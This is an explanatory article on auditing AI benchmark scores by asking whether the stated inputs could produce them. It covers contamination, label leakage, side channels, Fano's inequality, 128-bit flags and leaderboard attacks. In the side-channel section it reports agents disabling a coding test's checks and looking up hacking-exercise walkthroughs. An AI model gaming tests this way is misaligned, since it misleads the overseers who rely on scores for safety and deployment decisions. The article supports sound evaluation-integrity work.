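# Auditing AI test scores by asking whether the inputs could have produced them

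## What a test score claims and how answers can reach a model by other routes

Developers test an AI model by giving it a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers, and counting how many it gets right. People treat the score as a measure of some skill, such as interpreting X-rays or fixing bugs in software. This is valid only if the model used that skill to get its answers. One way to check is to ask whether the inputs the model was given could have produced such a high score. If they couldn't, some of the information came from somewhere else.

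AI models can answer many questions about images correctly without receiving the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions, each with clinical images and five possible answers. The model answered 65.5% correctly. When they left out the images without mentioning that anything was missing, it still got 877 right, about 44%, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Across four frontier models and six benchmarks, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy on average without images.

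Some of that 44% probably comes from legitimate use of the text. A medical question often includes a written case history, and a good doctor could rule out an option or two from that alone. Asadi and colleagues also do not think that models never use images. But 65.5% is not a measure of how well GPT-5.1 reads medical images, because the model keeps two thirds of that score without them.

### The argument in four steps

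The reasoning behind an audit of this kind goes as follows.

1. List the stated inputs, meaning everything the test's designers say the model may use: the prompt, the permitted tools, and general knowledge that the model acquired without seeing the test.
2. Work out the ceiling, which is the best expected score any method could reach from the stated inputs alone.
3. Run the test and observe a score above the ceiling, by more than luck would explain.
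4. Conclude that the model had another channel (a further route by which information about the correct answer reached it) or that the ceiling was wrong.

Most of the difficulty is in the second step. The ceiling without pictures must be higher than the chance level, because the text legitimately helps, but nobody knows exactly how much higher. The chance level is the score of a guesser who knows only the answer format and how often each answer occurs. On the medical questions it is roughly 20%. It is easy to calculate, but a score above it proves little by itself.

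The argument is stronger when the inputs plainly lack something the answer needs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. The model gets a written description of a problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, and hidden tests check the model's fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a new parameter called "edit_only", which the description never mentions. A programmer could fix the described problem and still fail the tests, so the highest pass rate achievable from the description should be close to zero. GPT-5.2 passed after recalling, in its written reasoning, that such a parameter was added in about version 4.1 or 4.2 of Django, the web framework the task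 comes from.

OpenAI takes this as a sign that the model had seen the answer in training. But Django's release notes are public, and a working Django programmer may well have read them, so one could object that this was ordinary general knowledge and the ceiling was too low. The "or" in the fourth step covers cases like this one. Deciding between the two explanations takes further evidence, which OpenAI collected.

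### Clever Hans

A famous early audit of this kind tested a horse called Hans. In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, was exhibiting Hans in Berlin, where the horse answered questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read, spell and know the calendar. In September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager who knew how trainers cue animals, watched the horse and found no trickery. That autumn the psychologist Oskar Pfungst ran controlled experiments.

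Pfungst's main idea in *Clever Hans* (1911) was to vary whether the questioner knew the answer. In one test, an experimenter showed the horse a number card that nobody present could see. Hans tapped the right number in 8% of 49 trials, compared with 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew the number. For sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans had both. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the questioners knew the totals. Pfungst alternated the two conditions to rule out tiredness or bad mood as the cause of the failures. Over all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not.

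A horse that could add would have done equally well whether or not the questioner knew the answer. Hans's score depended almost entirely on the questioner's knowledge, which was not part of the problem he was given.

That showed that a channel existed, but Pfungst still had to find it. He fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner, and in only 2 of 35 in which he certainly could not, so the signal was visual. Pfungst watched von Osten closely and found that questioners unknowingly bent forward very slightly after asking, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads up by a tiny amount when the count reached the right number, which stopped it. Pfungst then gave the signals on purpose. He asked Hans to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the count reached 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six trials of this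 sort gave similar results.

The commission had looked for the kinds of signal its members knew about, and such a search can't rule out other kinds. Pfungst's own controls also failed once. In a series of calendar questions, Hans got 4 of 14 right although the questioner didn't know the answers. The horse's keeper was present and knew those four dates.

### Four ways for an answer to get in

Answers can reach an AI model through many more channels than a schoolmaster's nod, and people who audit tests sort these channels roughly by where the fault occurs.

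Contamination means that test questions or answers, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, since many benchmarks are on the public web and developers train on the public web. OpenAI's follow-up on SWE-bench Verified found clear cases. In one, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given little more than a task's ID number and reproduced details of the problem description and the reference fix word for word, including the line numbers of the change. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, also count lightly reworded copies. Under their definition, a request for a Python function to check prime numbers is still contaminated if the test version merely adds a sentence telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. They acknowledge that others disagree, because it is hard to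 separate recall from reasoning in such cases.

Label leakage is mostly a problem for models that predict an outcome from a table of records. It occurs when a feature, or the way someone split the data into training and test sets, gives the model information about the answer that it would not have in real use. Suppose a hospital wants to predict at admission which patients have pneumonia, and its old records include the antibiotics that each patient later received. The model will score well on the old records but much worse on new patients at admission, because nobody has prescribed them anything yet.

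A side channel is an unintended way to get the answer, or just a pass, during the test. Side channels matter most for agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched test logs at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and found agents looking up published walkthroughs for the hacking exercises they were supposed to solve. Other agents disabled the checks in a coding test, which let them pass without solving it. Sometimes evaluators leave the answers where an agent can find them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of government evaluators called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns about solution files left in the testing environment.

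An artefact is a regularity in how people wrote the test that lets a model guess answers without the intended skill. Asadi and colleagues trained a small language model that cannot process images on 100,000 chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average, because it had learned which answers questions of this type tend to have. The underlying model was released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

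Keeping these apart matters because a fix for one may do nothing for another. For example, the US standards agency NIST started an evaluation programme in July 2026 that keeps its test data from model developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Such secrecy is a good defence against contamination, but it would not have stopped the text-only X-ray model from beating the radiologists, because the held-out questions followed the same patterns as the public ones.

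### What depends on the score

Companies use these scores to make decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) described the ability to complete software tasks autonomously as a key component of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. By February 2026, OpenAI had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because, it said, improvements increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. A later OpenAI post, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, states that test results inform the company's deployment and safety decisions and that flawed tests can misrepresent safety cases, which are a developer's arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

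A leak makes a model look more capable than it is, and how much harm that does depends on who relies on the score. The harm is serious if a hospital buys an X-ray reader because of an inflated score. A developer that overestimates its model's hacking ability may only be more cautious than necessary, though it also can no longer tell whether the next model is better.

Faulty tasks can also make scores too low. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that an earlier model often failed and found that 59.4% had serious faults in their tests or descriptions, so a correct fix could fail. Contamination raises scores, and a single percentage can reflect both effects. The faulty tasks turned out to be useful for detecting contamination, because a model that passes a task nobody could pass from its description has probably already seen the answer.

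The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity. Roughly, this means that the result comes from what the evaluator meant to test and not from a flaw in the set-up.

### Bits, hints and false accusations

Information theory measures the information that reaches a model in bits. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an answer before getting any clue to it. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit because one yes-or-no question settles it, and a question with four equally likely options has 2 bits because settling it takes two such questions. In general, the entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible answer and the sum runs over all of them. If option A is correct 70% of the time and the other three options 10% each,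 the entropy drops to about 1.36 bits. A guesser who always picks A will then score 70%, so 25% would be the wrong chance level.

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a clue and an answer, it is the entropy of the answer minus the average entropy that remains after seeing the clue. If a friend peeks at the coin and reports it truthfully, the report provides 1 bit. If the friend misreports a random quarter of the tosses, it provides only about 0.19 bits, and if the friend looked at some other coin, it provides none. On the four-option question, with all options equally likely, a hint that rules out two wrong options provides 1 bit and raises the best possible average score from 25% to 50%. When the mutual information between the stated inputs and the answers is zero, no method of using those inputs can score above chance on average.

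A guesser can score well above the average by luck. The false positive rate is the probability that a check flags a model that had no access to the answers. Suppose an auditor accuses anyone who calls at least nine out of ten coin tosses correctly. An honest guesser does that about 1.1% of the time. On a test of 20 four-option questions, a rule that flags anyone with ten or more right would flag a pure guesser about 1.4% of the time. The chance of at least one false accusation grows with the number of tests. If the auditor applies the coin rule to 100 honest guessers, the chance of accusing at least one of them is about two in three.

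The false positive rate is the share of models that a check flags among those that never saw the answers. People often confuse it with the probability that a flagged model never saw them. Suppose 10 models out of 1,000 saw the answers, and a check has a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag about 10 of the other 990. Even if it also flags all 10 that saw the answers, about half of the flagged models will not have seen them.

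## Working out the best score the stated inputs allow

An auditor who suspects that a score is too high first needs to know the highest score the stated inputs allow. If the auditor knows how likely each answer is given those inputs, finding that maximum takes only a short calculation.

Let X stand for the stated inputs, Y for the correct answer and Z for the model's output. For an input x, each possible answer y is correct with probability p(y|x). The best strategy is to always give the most probable answer, which is correct with probability max p(y|x). The ceiling on the score is the average of this probability over the test inputs, written E[max p(y|x)].

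Suppose a test has four options per question, and a guesser who hasn't read the text has no reason to favor any of them. The text rules out two options in half of the questions and doesn't help in the other half. The best possible score is 50% on the first half and 25% on the second, so the ceiling is 37.5%, compared with a chance level of 25%.

Computer security researchers use the same quantity. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, calls it conditional vulnerability, the chance that an attacker who sees a program's output can guess a secret in one try. Gupta, Wever and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Information Leakage Detection through Approximate Bayes-optimal Prediction*, compare an ideal guesser that picks the most probable answer given the input with one that always picks the most common answer. The first guesser's accuracy is the ceiling and the second's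 is the chance level. Gupta and colleagues use the gap between them to measure how much a system's observable behaviour reveals about a secret. In a test, this gap measures how much the stated inputs legitimately contribute to the score.

The ceiling also depends on the scoring rule. If 99% of the patients in a test are healthy, a program that always answers "healthy" is 99% accurate, and even a complete leak can add only one percentage point. The balanced error rate avoids this problem by averaging the error rates for sick and healthy patients. It has its own lowest achievable value, and *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2026) shows how to estimate that value from data.

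### The data-processing inequality

The inputs also limit how much information about the answer the output can contain. The derivation starts from the chain rule for mutual information, one of the standard results that Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, collect. Two sources together provide what the first provides, plus whatever the second adds for someone who already has the first. The order makes no difference, so

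I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z|X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X|Z)

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information that the output adds about the answer for someone who already knows the inputs.

Now assume that the model has no other channel. Its output then depends on the answer only through the inputs, and someone who knows the inputs learns nothing more about the answer by looking at the output. That makes I(Y;Z|X) zero. The last term, I(Y;X|Z), is never negative, so

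I(Y;Z) ≤ I(Y;X)

A model cannot get more information about the answer than its inputs contain, however long it reasons about them. This is the data-processing inequality. Randomness in how the model picks its words doesn't help, because that randomness is independent of the answer.

Without the assumption, rearranging the first equation gives

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ I(Y;Z) − I(Y;X)

If a model's outputs contain 1.5 bits of information per question about the answers and the inputs contain only 1 bit, at least half a bit per question must have come from other channels. If there were several leaks, this minimum applies to their combined total.

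### From a score to a number of bits

Auditors see a score and have to convert it into bits themselves. The usual tool is Fano's inequality. Let Pₑ be the share of wrong answers and M the number of options. Imagine someone who knows the model's output and wants to work out the correct answer. They can first ask whether the output is right. That resolves H₂(Pₑ) bits, where H₂ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with that probability. If the output is wrong, M − 1 options remain, and choosing among them takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits. The uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing the output is therefore limited:

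H(Y|Z) ≤ H₂(Pₑ) + Pₑ log₂(M − 1)

Subtracting the right-hand side from H(Y), the uncertainty at the start, gives the least information the outputs can contain.

If a model scores 60% on the test with the 37.5% ceiling, Fano's inequality gives 2 − 0.97 − 0.63, or about 0.40 bits per question. The inputs contain 0.5 bits per question on average, since the text provides 1 bit in half of the questions. Subtracting 0.5 from 0.40 gives a negative number and so shows no leak, even though 60% is far above the ceiling. This is because a one-letter answer discards part of what the inputs contain, so comparing the totals understates the excess.

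A variant that Scarlett and Cevher describe, based on a different proof, does better. Applied to each input separately and then averaged, it says that for a score s above a ceiling c,

I(Y;Z|X) ≥ s log₂(s/c) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − c))

For 60% against 37.5%, the result is about 0.15 bits per question from outside the stated inputs.

The variant also helps when some answers are much more common than others, which Scarlett and Cevher list as a weakness of the ordinary version. Suppose a test has 1,000 possible diagnoses, "healthy" is right 90% of the time, and nearly all the other patients have the same disease. A model with no useful inputs is reported to score 95%. At that score, the ordinary inequality allows up to 0.78 bits of remaining uncertainty about the diagnosis, but there were only about 0.47 bits before seeing the inputs, so it doesn't require the inputs to provide any information.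 The variant requires them to provide at least 0.024 bits per patient.

### How large a hidden message must be

Mutual information is an average, and it can be a poor guide to how easily someone could guess an answer. Smith shows this with two small programs that handle a secret number, say one 64 bits long. The first program prints the whole secret if it is a multiple of 8 and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints the last 9 bits. The second leaks slightly more by mutual information, 9 bits against about 8.2. But an attacker who sees the first program's output can guess the secret at least one time in eight, while one who sees the second's has a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance.

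Smith therefore measures a leak by how much it multiplies the chance of a correct guess. This leads to a simple bound. Suppose that besides its stated inputs, a model receives a hidden message of b bits, so the message has at most 2^b possible values. For any input x and any one value of the message, the probability that the message has that value and the model's guess is right is at most max p(y|x). Adding up over the 2^b values gives

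best score with the message ≤ 2^b × ceiling

Smith proved that the factor is exactly the number of possible outputs when every secret is equally likely and the secret fully determines the output. Dodis, Ostrovsky and colleagues proved the general inequality in *Fuzzy Extractors* (2008), a paper on making cryptographic keys from fingerprints and other noisy data. The inequality holds for any distribution of secrets and for a guesser who already has other information, as a model with stated inputs does.

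The same limit applies to tests that give partial credit. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) reports a theorem that shows this for any way of rewarding a guess, as long as no reward is negative. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover tests that deduct marks for wrong answers.

### Half marks with the question removed

Suppose an auditor removes the questions from a test with four equally likely options per question and shows a model only the options. If the options contain no clues to the answers, the highest expected score is 25%, but the model gets 50% right.

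Fano's inequality requires at least 2 − 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 bits per question. A simpler but weaker form of the inequality, I ≥ (1 − Pₑ) log₂ M − 1, gives zero here. Under the message bound, doubling the success rate from 25% to 50% requires a message of at least 1 bit.

The two figures differ because Fano's inequality measures how much information a message carries about the answer, while the message bound counts how many different messages are needed. For example, a friend might name an option for each question, choosing the right one half the time and otherwise a wrong one at random. The model would score 50% by copying the friend. Each of the friend's messages is 2 bits long because it can name any of four options, but it is so unreliable that it carries only 0.21 bits of information about the answer. A 1-bit message that truthfully narrows the answer to the first two or last two options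 also gets the model to 50%, and it carries a full bit of information about the answer. A shorter message can't help with a single question, because it would have only one possible value and so carry no information.

A model that had memorised the answers to a third of the questions and guessed the rest would also average 50%, with 0.67 bits per question. Bounds that Gupta and colleagues use imply that if 50% is the best score a source of information allows on such a test, the source contains between 0.21 and 1 bits per question. A model that scores 50% but makes poor use of the leaked information may have received more.

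Over a whole test, one message can serve many questions, which lowers the message bound to match Fano's. On 1,000 such questions, a pure guesser has less than a 1 in 2²⁰⁷ chance of getting 500 or more right. A message of b bits can multiply this chance by at most 2^b, so the model needs a message of at least 207 bits, or about 0.21 bits per question, to have an even chance of reaching 500. An auditor who doesn't know how the leak works can therefore claim only 0.21 bits per question. To claim 1 bit per question, the auditor must also assume that every question had its own message of the same size.

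*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) uses this argument to protect test data that analysts consult repeatedly. If a misleading result has probability β by chance alone, its probability is at most 2^k β after an analyst has received k bits of feedback. Ten bits can therefore raise the probability from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

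GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the medical images, which also implies about 0.21 bits of information per question if the five answers are equally common. This score isn't evidence of a leak, because the case histories may legitimately have supplied all of that information.

### A 128-bit random flag

In many hacking exercises, the evaluators hide a string called a flag, and an agent shows that it has succeeded by reporting the flag. If the evaluators generate a new random 128-bit flag for every run, an agent that can't reach the flag has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of guessing it in one try, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. With a trillion guesses, the chance is only about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

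If the agent reports the right flag, luck is not a plausible explanation. By the message bound, an agent must receive at least 127 bits about the flag to report it correctly on its first guess in at least half of its runs. Fano's inequality is much less useful for long secrets. In Smith's example, a program reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit number. Fano's inequality guarantees only that an attacker fails at least 81% of the time, but the real failure rate is above 99.999999%.

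This proves that the agent had access to the flag, but not how it got the flag. The agent may have broken into the target machine as intended, found a solution file that the evaluators left behind, or read the flag in a log. The 128 bits are the same in each case, so no calculation on the output can distinguish these routes.

The proof also depends on the flag being random and new. If a script generates the flag from the time of day in seconds, there are only 86,400 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and an agent with enough guesses could try them all. If the evaluators reuse one flag for years and someone publishes it, the agent could have learned it from its training data.

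### A leaderboard as a channel

A competition can leak its answers through the scores it publishes. A test with 1,000 items has 1,001 possible scores, from 0 to 1,000 right, so each score reveals at most log₂ 1,001 bits, or about 10. Smith does the same calculation for a secret ballot, where publishing the tally of k votes for one candidate leaks log₂(k + 1) bits about who voted for whom.

If the items are yes-or-no questions with random answers, the answer key has 1,000 bits, and nobody can be sure of recovering it from fewer than 101 scores. The real number is higher, because nearly all random submissions score close to 500, so each score reveals only about 6 bits. But a competitor can recover the whole key in at most 1,001 submissions by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score goes up.

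A competitor doesn't need the whole key to climb the rankings. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit k random answer sheets.
2. Keep the ones that scored at least half.
3. For each item, submit the answer that most of the kept sheets gave.

Each kept sheet agrees with the key slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. With k submissions on n items, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n). By a rough calculation, a competitor who makes 100 submissions on 1,000 items would score about 57%. Reaching that score takes only about 15 bits of information about the key, a small part of what 100 scores could provide.

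Blum and Hardt tried the attack in a simulation with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public leaderboard. On an ordinary leaderboard, the attacker's public score became strongly inflated, but the same submission did no better than a coin toss on the other 8,000 labels.

Rounding the scores helps less than one might expect. On a 1,000-item test, rounding to the nearest three percentage points or so only cuts the information in a score from about 10 bits to about 5. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, mainly limited how often people could submit, and to some extent also limited the precision of scores. Blum and Hardt's "Ladder" leaderboard instead publishes a new score only if it beats the competitor's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one, so most submissions reveal very little. Its worst-case error grows with the logarithm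 of the number of submissions, while an ordinary leaderboard's error grows with the square root. This protection weakens if people cheat by using several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of test items needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

These are worst cases, and real competitors often don't behave this way. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in a Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality and found that public scores differed from scores on the hidden part of the test by no more than random variation would explain. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who only check whether their latest attempt clearly beats their best one are, in effect, already following the Ladder's rule.

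The same channel exists whenever developers use test scores to decide what to do next. Dwork and colleagues mention tuning a model's settings and deciding when to stop training. This can inflate a score even if no answers appear in the training data.

### General knowledge

The calculations above are exact, but they need p(y|x), and x has to include all the information the model may legitimately use. For a question about the capital of France, general knowledge determines the answer, so the ceiling is 100% and no score can exceed it. For the Django task, the ceiling depends on whether the release notes count as general knowledge. Nobody has a list of what a large language model has learned, or can say exactly which parts it would have learned without exposure to the test.

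The bounds are therefore strongest for answers that no amount of knowledge could predict, such as random strings, coin tosses, or the position of the correct option after a shuffle. For other answers, the auditor has to estimate the best possible score, and the conclusion depends on how accurate that estimate is.

### Computing cost

Mutual information also does not measure how hard it is to extract an answer. A question that asks for the prime factors of a 600-digit number has a ceiling of 100%, because the number determines its factors, so the audit would not flag a model that copied them from a leaked answer key. Smith acknowledges that this approach assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, and says that combining it with the computational view used in cryptography would be valuable but difficult.

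Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer an alternative. They first choose a family V of predictors, for example all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor f takes an input x and assigns a probability f[x](y) to every possible answer. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average penalty that any member of the family can achieve, where the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer:

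H_V(Y|X) = lowest average of −log f[x](y), over all f in V

Usable information is the amount by which the input reduces this penalty:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

where H_V(Y) is the lowest penalty without any input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a limited family it behaves differently. Xu and colleagues give the example of a text encrypted with RSA, a standard encryption method, under a public key that everyone knows. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the text, so the encrypted version contains exactly as much information as the original. For any ordinary language-processing program, the encrypted version contains almost no usable information, and decrypting it creates some. Usable information therefore violates the data-processing inequality, and Xu and colleagues regard this as an advantage.

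An auditor can set a lower, more realistic ceiling by asking how well a reasonable family of predictors could do with the inputs. But a model could then innocently score above the ceiling by being better than the predictors in that family. It may have had more time to reason, or a tool that none of them had. The ceiling also rises whenever someone finds a better method.

Usable information is easier to estimate, though. Xu and colleagues prove that one can estimate it reliably from a sample if the family of predictors is not too complex, whereas mutual information is notoriously hard to estimate when the inputs are large. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines a conditional form that measures the excess, meaning the usable information that one source adds beyond another. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses a version for single items,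 which can be negative when a predictor would have done better to ignore the input.

### Scores below the ceiling

A score above the ceiling is evidence that the model got information from outside the stated inputs, but a score below the ceiling doesn't rule this out. Suppose that the ceiling on a test is 90% and that a model could get 60% using only the stated inputs. A leak that raises its score to 80% inflates the result by a third but leaves it under the ceiling.

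The extreme case is a test whose inputs fully determine the answers, such as a set of arithmetic problems. A model could copy every answer from a stolen key and get 100%, yet the excess information I(Y;Z|X) would be zero because the problems already determine every answer in the key. To catch this model, an auditor has to change the test, for example by removing part of each problem so that the rest no longer determines the answer.

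## Estimating the ceiling from data and testing whether a score beats it

For most real tests, nobody knows how likely each answer is given the inputs, so an auditor has to estimate the ceiling from data. One way is to ask many people to label the same items. If 80% choose the same answer for an item, that answer gets a probability of about 0.8. Researchers call this probability a soft label, while a hard label names only one answer.

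Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, used soft labels to estimate the ceiling for questions with two possible answers. Let c be the probability that the answer to an item is "yes". The best guesser picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability min(c, 1 − c). The average of this over all items is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any method can reach:

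estimated Bayes error = average of min(c, 1 − c)

For three items with c equal to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the average of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 is about 0.23, so the ceiling is about 77%. The calculation uses only the labels, so a hospital could run it on its doctors' confidence in each diagnosis without sharing any patient records.

If the soft labels are exact and there are n items, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.7 percentage points for 10,000 items and about 3 points for 500.

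### Too few labellers

Soft labels usually come from a small number of people, and the resulting noise biases the estimate downward. Suppose an item is a toss-up, so it should contribute 0.5 to the average. Three labellers will split two to one three quarters of the time, and the item will then contribute 1/3. The rest of the time they will all agree, and it will contribute zero. On average the item contributes only 0.25. With a single labeller it would always contribute zero.

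Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration*, proved that this bias, which comes from noise in averaging a limited number of votes, can make the estimated error too low but never too high. The ceiling therefore comes out too high, and the auditor may miss a leak.

Ishida and colleagues remove the bias by using one more fact about each item, whether "yes" or "no" is really the more likely answer. If it is "yes", the auditor uses the share of "no" votes, even when that share is above one half. For the toss-up item, the high and low values then cancel out, and the average is the correct 0.5. This method doubles the guaranteed margin of error. The bigger problem is that somebody has to know the more likely answer for every item, which is often what the labellers were supposed to find out.

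Collecting more votes also helps. For 10,000 images with about 50 votes each, Ushio and colleagues showed that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points. The earlier bound was 56 percentage points.

### A false alarm on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and ships. A companion dataset, CIFAR-10H, has votes from about 50 people on each of the 10,000 test images. Ishida and colleagues split the ten classes into two groups in four different ways and compared the estimated Bayes error with the errors of four image classifiers. In all four versions, one of the classifiers, a Vision Transformer, had a lower error rate than the estimated minimum. Its error rate for telling animals from vehicles was 0.05%, or five images in 10,000.

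Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the model was overfitted to the test set, which contains copies of some training images. Its error rose slightly when they tested it on a version without the copies, and much more on a newly collected test set. This suggests some overfitting, but both errors were still below the estimated minimum.

The better explanation was in the soft labels. The people who built CIFAR-10 searched the web for pictures of each class, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels and then had labellers remove the mistakes, so each official label came from the search that found the full-sized picture. The CIFAR-10H labellers saw only the shrunken image and had to choose among ten classes. They were often unsure about images whose official label was reliable, and their doubts pushed up the estimated error.

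To check this, Ishida and colleagues scored the model against labels drawn at random from the CIFAR-10H votes. If 80% of people call an image a cat, a model that answers "cat" will be wrong 20% of the time under this scoring. The model's error was now equal to or slightly above the estimated minimum. That minimum was correct for predicting the votes but not the official labels, and the model had not cheated. A confidence interval could not have revealed the problem, because it accounts only for random variation.

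The same thing can happen without any change in the images. Votes measure how well people can read an image, and a model may read it better. Human disagreement is therefore a risky basis for a ceiling when the audited model is better than the labellers.

Ushio and colleagues offer a repair that uses the official labels to correct the votes. If about 60% of voters said "animal" for a group of images and 99% of those images are officially animals, the corrected soft label is 0.99. Their preferred method, isotonic regression, goes as follows:

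1. Sort the items by their original soft label.
2. Find the sequence of values that best fits the official labels and never decreases along this order.
3. Use these values as the new soft labels.

The method requires only that the votes rank the items correctly, but it converges slowly. Its guaranteed error shrinks at best with the cube root of the number of items, so halving the error takes at least eight times as many items.

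Other ways of correcting the votes can fail badly. Suppose half the images are animals and anyone can tell which. A procedure that assigns 0.5 to every image is perfectly calibrated, since half of the images with that value are animals, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50% when the true value is zero. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Ushio and colleagues found that a method that sorts items into 25 bins gave an estimated minimum error well above the error an ordinary network achieved, so an auditor who relied on it would have accused that network too.

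### Ceilings for AUC

Medical models are often scored by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, with ties counting as half. Ushio and colleagues extended the soft-label method to AUC and the balanced error rate in September 2026. For two patients with disease probabilities c and c′, the best ranking puts the one with the higher probability first. If θ is the share of patients who are sick, then

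best AUC = 1 − average of min(c(1 − c′), c′(1 − c)) / (2θ(1 − θ))

where the average runs over pairs of patients.

Suppose a tenth of patients have a 50% chance of a disease and the rest have none. Always answering "healthy" gives the best possible accuracy, 95%, but an AUC of only 0.5, when the best possible AUC is about 0.974.

Estimating the AUC ceiling takes a lot of data when a disease is rare. In this example, the guaranteed margin with 10,000 patients is about 0.09, which is too wide to be useful, and reducing it to 0.01 would take almost 800,000 patients. These figures are for the worst case, and resampling the data can give a narrower interval.

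The 2026 paper also gives a way to check an estimator when the true optimum is unknown. The auditor replaces a known share ν of the labels with random ones that have the same proportion of positives. The lowest achievable balanced error rate, b, must then become (1 − ν)b + ν/2. If the best existing classifier has a balanced error rate of 10%, b lies between 0 and 10%. After 80% of the labels are replaced, the right value lies between 40% and 42%, so an estimator that returns 45% is faulty. The check assumes that the existing classifier's 10% is genuine, so an auditor needs a classifier that is not itself under suspicion.

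The method only covers questions with two answers. It also doesn't cover distortions that vary arbitrarily from item to item, such as when labellers are overconfident about some kinds of patient and too cautious about others.

### Wrong answer keys

Most language-model benchmarks have one official answer per question and no votes. General knowledge often settles the true answer, so the ceiling would be 100% if every official answer were right. If 30 of 500 official answers are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 470, or 94%.

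An early example was MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Gema and colleagues had experts recheck part of it and published the result as MMLU-Redux. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) cites this work as showing that errors in MMLU were common enough to change the ranking of models.

Newer and harder benchmarks have had higher rates of faults. FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, had 350 problems, according to the organisation's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42% of that total. Some corrections may have changed only the wording, so the share of wrong answers could be lower. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 40% of the labels it examined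 in ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, are wrong. Hard benchmarks are especially prone to faults because selecting items that models get wrong also selects items with wrong labels.

The same effect makes many published error rates misleading. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) checked about 1,000 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models agreed on an answer other than the official one, and found that the official answer was wrong in 23.8% of them. The paper points out that this rate applies only to suspicious questions. *From Small to Large* (2026) flagged 125 of 612 medical questions, most of them chosen because models got them wrong or disagreed. Removing all 125 raised each model's accuracy by only two or three percentage points.

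OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the 731 public programming tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If correct solutions failed all of those tasks, the ceiling would be about 70%, but models have reached 80.3%. This doesn't prove a leak, because some broken tasks have lax tests that let incomplete solutions pass. OpenAI's agent-assisted review classed 27.4% of all tasks as broken, including about 4.1% with lax tests. Excluding the lax-test tasks from the broken group raises the ceiling to about 77%, which is still below 80.3%. But a model can sometimes guess an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, so some of the remaining broken tasks may still be solvable.

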